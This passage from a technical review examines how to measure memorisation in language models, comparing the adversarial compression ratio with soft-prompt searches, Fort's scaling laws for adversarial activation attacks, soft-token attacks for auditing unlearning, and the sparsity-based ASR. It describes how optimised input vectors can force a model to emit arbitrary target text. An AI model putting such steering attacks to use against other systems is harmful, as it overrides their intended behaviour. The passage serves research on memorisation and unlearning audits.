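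Dang and Mohaisen also show how much the share of texts counted as memorised depends on the definition of memorisation. They ran a completion test on the famous quotations from the ACR experiments. Pythia-410M completed 76% of them, the 1.4-billion-parameter model 73%, and the 12-billion-parameter model 46%. The compressible share instead rises with model size, and was 47% at 1.4 billion parameters. The percentage of quotations a model has memorised therefore means little unless the definition is given. Dang and Mohaisen conclude that a threshold for the ACR should take account of how well the particular model compresses ordinary text, as matched controls would.

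### Evidence in court

Schwarzschild and colleagues hoped that the ACR would give courts and regulators a way to measure how far a model contains a particular text. Cooper and colleagues warn that people who cite memorisation research in lawsuits don't always consider whether it supports their claims. Neither paper gives an example of a court or regulator relying on the ACR, or reports how much weight one has given to a prompt's simplicity.

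The legal relevance of a short prompt would depend on what the law prohibits. Schwarzschild and colleagues describe views ranging from treating training itself as a violation to treating only word-for-word output as one. If training is the violation, the question is whether the text was in the training data, and a ratio above 1 is weak evidence that it was, as Brunson's remark shows. Training records would settle the question more directly.

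If the concern is what the model outputs rather than what it stores, the kind of prompt matters. The 14 fragments that produce Gretzky's line include "Zach", "Evangel" and "Carol Brown". Nobody is likely to type them, and finding them required access to the model's weights, so they are poor evidence of how often ordinary users receive the text. A plain request that produced the same line would be much better evidence, even if it contained more tokens.

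The ACR is most relevant if the violation is that the model contains a copy. It then matters less that the prompt is odd, but it matters a great deal whether compression shows storage. An expert who reported only a ratio of 1.21 for Gretzky's line would have to explain why Brunson's remark reached 1.05. Running 99 well-matched controls as well would let the expert estimate how often the same procedure gives such a ratio for texts the model has never seen.

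## What changes when the prompt is made of vectors instead of tokens?

Comparing one quotation with 99 matched controls takes 100 prompt searches, so a faster search would be very useful. Soft prompts make the search faster because each position can hold any vector, not just the embedding of a real token. But a vector can carry far more information than a token, so a short soft prompt is much weaker evidence of memorisation.

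Ordinary gradient descent works on vectors because the search never has to round the result to real tokens. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, roughly as much computing as three forward passes, while a GCG step with 512 candidates takes 512 forward passes. So 3,000 steps of gradient descent take about as much computing as 9,000 forward passes, compared with up to 307,000 for the token search on Hamlet's line.

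The difference in information is even larger. In Llama 3.1 8B, each vector has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits per number, whereas a token from the model's vocabulary of 128,256 carries about 17 bits. One vector therefore has enough bits to specify any sequence of up to about 3,860 tokens. The counting argument, which shows that almost no text has a short token prompt, rules out very little for vector prompts.

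### How much text can one vector produce?

In practice, models can use only part of that capacity, but it is still a lot. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, trained a separate vector for each text and left the model unchanged. They used passages from old books, fan fiction published after October 2024, and random sequences of English words. The table gives the longest texts, in tokens, for which one vector made the model predict more than 99% of the tokens correctly:

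| Model | Books | New fan fiction | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 80 | 80 | 65 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 160 | 192 | 139 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 512 | 316 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 | 1,568 | 792 |

The books were in Pythia's training data and probably in Llama's, but the fan fiction was too recent to be in either. The books had no clear advantage over the fan fiction, so a working soft prompt for a passage doesn't show that the model has seen the passage before.

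The results vary less between kinds of text when measured in bits. On Llama-3.1-8B, a vector reduced the number of bits needed to encode a text by about 4,870 for books, 4,770 for fan fiction and 4,540 for random words. One vector is usually enough to reproduce a text if the model needs fewer bits than this to encode it without the vector. Fewer random words fit because each one takes more bits. More of a memorised text would fit because it would take few bits, but a single forward pass can measure that number without any search.

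The length of text that a prompt can reproduce grows almost in proportion to its number of vectors. Sixteen vectors made Llama-3.2-1B reproduce 7,168 tokens, 14 times as many as one vector did. Searches of 5,000 steps took between a dozen seconds and 20 minutes on one A100 GPU.

These vector prompts are short only in the number of positions they occupy, so they don't compress text in the usual sense. Kuratov and colleagues calculate that the vector for a 1,568-token text takes up more disk space than the text itself.

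Their 99% criterion also allows some errors, which matter a lot when the model generates the text itself. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,568 tokens on Llama-3.1-8B. With teacher forcing, the model got 99.96% of the tokens right, but under greedy decoding it averaged only 40%. The remaining errors tend to occur at the first or second token, and after a wrong start the model continues a different text.

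They therefore trained the vector on the first token alone until the model produced it, then on the first two, and so on, each time starting from the previous vector. They stopped when they could no longer get every token right within a fixed number of steps. Under greedy decoding, the resulting vectors reproduced an average of 1,438 tokens exactly, so the original estimate was only slightly too high. *Memory Tokens* (2025) also reports that a single trained vector can make an unchanged model generate a text word for word.

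However, the vector doesn't seem to give the model a usable version of the text. Tarasov and colleagues put trained vectors in front of the openings of multiple-choice questions and left the openings in place. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, fell from 61.9% to 40.8%. On a test where the model had to write its answers, almost none were valid, whereas a random vector did little harm. The researchers conclude that the trained vector steers the model into reciting the text and disrupts its normal processing.

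### How control grows with the number of vectors

Fort (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens*, measured this kind of steering with targets made of random tokens, which the model can't have memorised. He started with a random context and changed the vectors of its first $a$ tokens to make the model continue with the target. In one example, the prompt was "A simple math problem: 1 + 2 =". Changing 25 of the 1,024 numbers in the first token's vector made the model answer "turtle", and changing all 1,024 made it output a 40-token poem.

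For each number of controlled vectors, he estimated the target length $t_{\max}$ at which the model got half the tokens right. This length grew in proportion to $a$:

$$t_{\max} = \kappa a$$

On Pythia-1.4B, $t_{\max}$ was about 124 tokens for one vector, 262 for two, 511 for four and 910 for eight. The multiplier $\kappa$ differs between models. If only a fraction of the numbers in each vector can change, $t_{\max}$ falls to the same fraction of its full value.

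Fort then calculated how many input bits it takes to control one output bit. A vector of $d$ numbers with $p$ bits each has $dp$ bits, and it controls $\kappa$ tokens of $\log_2 V$ bits each, where $V$ is the vocabulary size:

$$\chi = \frac{dp}{\kappa \log_2 V}$$

For Pythia-1.4B, Fort's final estimate of $\kappa$ is 128.4, so $\chi$ is $(2{,}048 \times 16)/(128.4 \times 15.6)$, or about 16. Across five Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, $\chi$ ranged from 15 to 25. Fort stresses how stable this is, though the other three models he tested had higher values, up to 49 for Phi-1.

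These values depend on the success criterion and the search effort. Fort's searches ran for only 300 steps and counted as successful if at least half the tokens were correct. With up to 5,000 steps, Kuratov and colleagues got more than 99% of the tokens right for random word sequences of about the same length on Pythia-1.4B. The linear growth is therefore more informative than the exact number of bits.

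Fort also replaced tokens instead of changing vectors on the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. At each position in turn, he tested every token in the vocabulary and kept the best. Controlling one random output token took about 12 replaced tokens, controlling two took 17, and controlling four took 33. Overall, he estimates about eight input tokens per output token. On the same model, one vector controlled about 24 output tokens, roughly 200 times as many as one input token did.

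Using eight input tokens for each output token gives a compression ratio of about 0.12, far below 1. This agrees with the counting argument, but it doesn't predict the ratio for a quotation, because the targets were random and GCG might find shorter prompts than this simple search did. Tokens were more efficient per bit, needing about 8 input bits per output bit compared with 22 for vectors, but vectors are more powerful because they have many more bits.

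### Can a soft prompt show that unlearning failed?

Researchers have used soft prompts to recover text that a model was supposed to have forgotten. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested whether success means that the text was still there. They used questions about TOFU's invented authors and placed trained vectors after each question to make the model give a particular answer. If 3,000 steps weren't enough, they doubled the number of vectors, up to 16. The table shows the average number of vectors needed:

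| Version of the model | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original, not trained on TOFU | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Trained on TOFU | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Trained on TOFU, then unlearned (seven methods) | 3.06 to 3.40 | 3.11 to 3.33 |

The original model is the crucial comparison. It gave the answers about as readily as the model that had learned them, so producing an answer after unlearning is no evidence that the answer survived. (Llama 3 came out after TOFU, so it could have seen some of the data, but Llama 2 could not.)

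None of the differences was statistically significant, but the number of vectors varied widely from question to question, so the versions may still differ in how easy they are to steer. When Chen, Xu and colleagues allowed 10,000 steps, one or two vectors were enough for every answer on every version, so the count could barely differ between versions.

They also removed the question and tried to produce random strings of letters, digits and symbols. One vector was enough for strings of 150 characters, and ten were enough for more than 400. They found a working soft prompt for each of the five strings they tried at every reported length, though some searches needed several restarts. Their computing budget set the 400-character limit, so longer strings may be possible.

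A string of 150 characters, each chosen from 94 possibilities, contains about 980 bits, and a string of 400 contains about 2,600. Both are well below the roughly 4,500 bits that Kuratov and colleagues fitted into a single vector of the same size. The two studies therefore support each other, although they used different models and kinds of text.

The vectors themselves may differ depending on whether the model has learned the answer. Chen, Xu and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish vectors found on the original model from those found on the model trained on TOFU. It could separate the examples it was trained on, but its results on vectors from the unlearned models were inconclusive.

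This objection is stronger than the one to the ACR based on Brunson's remark. A token search on Llama 2 13B could barely compress that remark, whereas a soft prompt can make a model produce practically any text of ordinary length. The tester needs access to the model's weights and must know the target in advance, but GCG has the same requirements.

### Using sparsity instead of length

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) propose a faster substitute for the ACR in *Evaluating LLM Memorization Using Soft Token Sparsity*, which shares several researchers with the ACR paper. Their measure is meant to keep the speed of soft prompts but limit their power. The team had also noticed that one vector can produce arbitrary text of reasonable length, so counting vectors would be pointless. They use a single vector and count how many token embeddings it takes to build it.

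Let $E$ be the embedding matrix, with one row per token, and $c$ a list of coefficients, one for each token. The prompt is the single vector $cE$, a weighted sum of token embeddings. The coefficients can be any numbers, including negative ones. The count of those that are not zero is written $\lVert c \rVert_0$, and a sparse vector is one for which this count is low. The adversarial sparsity ratio, or ASR, is

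$$\mathrm{ASR}(M, y) = \frac{\sqrt{|y|}}{\lVert c^* \rVert_0}, \qquad c^* = \arg\min_c \lVert c \rVert_0 \ \text{ such that } \ M(cE) = y$$

A 16-token target that needs a mixture of 100 token embeddings has an ASR of 4/100, or 0.04. If it needs 400, the ASR is 0.01. As with the ACR, a higher ASR is meant to indicate stronger memorisation.

The square root has no theoretical basis. Feng and colleagues chose it because it separated memorised text from other text well in their experiments. If they chose it using the same texts on which they report the separation, the separation would probably be less clear on new texts.

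The published search method adds one token at a time:

1. Start with every coefficient at zero.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each coefficient.
3. Use the gradients to choose one new token for the mixture.
4. Adjust the coefficients of all the chosen tokens to minimise the loss.
5. Stop if the model produces the target, and otherwise go back to step 2.

In step 3, the pseudocode selects the token with the smallest gradient. This is probably a misprint, since the method it is based on, orthogonal matching pursuit, selects the largest. The search doesn't revise its earlier token choices, so it may miss a sparser mixture. Like MiniPrompt, it finds only an upper bound.

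Feng and colleagues describe the ASR as much more efficient to compute than the ACR but give no running times. The speedup depends on how many tokens the mixture needs. If each round takes 100 steps of gradient descent, a mixture of 125 tokens requires about as much compute as 37,500 forward passes, and a mixture of 400 tokens about as much as 120,000. The token searches described earlier take up to 307,000 forward passes for Hamlet's line and 2.6 million for the "power of light" passage. On these assumptions, the ASR is several times to several dozen times faster, with larger speedups on texts that are easy to produce.

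### How well does the ASR separate memorised text?

The first test used Pythia-1.4B and the four kinds of text from the ACR experiments. Feng and colleagues report that many famous quotations and a few Wikipedia sentences counted as memorised, but no news sentences did. Loss alone distinguished natural language from random tokens, but not the three kinds of natural text from one another.

The ASR and the ACR had a correlation of 0.716, so one accounts for about half the variation in the other. This makes the ASR useful for ranking texts, but not precise enough to replace the ACR in a dispute over a particular passage. Some of the correlation may come from the length of the target, which appears in the numerator of both ratios.

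The second test is more convincing because it compares the same texts before and after training. Feng and colleagues had a GPT model turn TOFU's questions and answers into 200 encyclopedia-style articles, one for each invented author. They left out 20 and repeated the others between 1 and 70 times in the training data, mixed with a million samples from the Pile. They then trained a Pythia-1.4B model further on this data and searched for sparse vectors that would make it produce answers to the original TOFU questions.

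For authors whose articles had appeared 20 times, significantly sparser vectors were enough to produce the answers after training than before. For the authors left out, sparsity did not detectably change (p = 0.748), although the loss on their answers fell (p = 0.00007). The model had evidently learned patterns common to all the invented authors, which affected the loss but not the ASR. However, a noisy measure could miss a small change, so the result doesn't prove that such patterns never affect the ASR.

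Since the answers were worded differently from the articles, Feng and colleagues suggest that the ASR can detect knowledge as well as exact wording. This could be useful for detecting private facts, but it makes the ASR a worse test for verbatim copies.

### Does limiting sparsity answer the objection?

The ASR only partly addresses this objection. Some vector can nearly always produce a given text, so the ASR measures how complicated that vector has to be. In the published tests, this measure varied with the model's exposure to the text. But Feng and colleagues didn't test it on any unlearned models, which the objection is about.

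The limit on how much information the prompt can hold is also much looser than it looks. At an ASR of about 0.04, the highest in the paper's comparison with the ACR, a 25-token target has a vector made from 125 token embeddings. Choosing 125 tokens out of 50,304 takes about 1,260 bits, and 125 coefficients of 16 bits each add 2,000. The target can contain at most 390 bits, even if all its tokens are random. So the prompt could in principle carry the whole target several times over, which is impossible for a token prompt shorter than the target.

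Fort's results suggest that models can use only a small part of those bits. On Pythia-1.4B, it took about 16 adjustable numbers to control one random output token. If a mixture of token embeddings worked at the same rate, a random target of $n$ tokens would need about $16n$ coefficients, and its ASR would be

$$\frac{\sqrt{n}}{16n} = \frac{1}{16\sqrt{n}}$$

That is about 0.031 for 4 tokens, 0.013 for 25 and 0.006 for 100. Longer texts would score lower even though the model had memorised none of them. The real rates will differ, because the ASR search can select which embeddings to mix and ordinary text is easier to produce than random tokens. But a single threshold could still be misleading for texts of different lengths.

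Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the ASR has no natural threshold like the ACR's value of 1. One vector in Pythia-1.4B has 2,048 numbers, so a mixture of at most 2,048 suitable embeddings can equal any vector. Every text that one vector can make the model produce therefore has an ASR above zero, and the ASR alone doesn't establish whether the model has memorised the text.

### What soft prompts are still good for

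Soft prompts work well for giving a model information in less space, when there is no need to show that the information was already in the model. In *AdaMem*, Sakhno, Davydenko and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to turn retrieved passages into vectors, and adapted a larger model to answer questions from them. The larger model answered 26.5% of questions in the PopQA set correctly without any passages, 60.2% with the full text, and 59.6% with vectors at a compression rate of 64. The score without passages is the control, since it measures how much of the information was already in the model.

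A sparse soft prompt could serve as a first filter when testing for memorisation. A tester could calculate the ASR for thousands of passages and run the slower token search on those with the highest values. Because the correlation is imperfect, this would miss some compressible texts, so it is better for finding examples than for estimating how many there are.

The best control is a second model that differs only in never having trained on the text, as in the experiment with invented authors. An unlearning auditor would compare the unlearned model with this second model, using the same number of steps and restarts for both. If producing the text takes equally complicated vectors on both models, the soft prompt gives no evidence that anything remains. Comparing the unlearned model only with its state before unlearning can't establish this.

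Where no such model exists, the suspected text can be compared with matched controls instead. This would also solve the problem of the missing threshold. ASR values are hard to interpret on their own, but the conformal test described earlier uses only the suspected text's rank among the controls. As with the ACR, the controls should match the suspected text in length.

The same test would be almost uninformative if it compared numbers of vectors. If one vector is enough for the suspected text and for all 99 controls, every control counts as a tie and $\hat p$ is 1.
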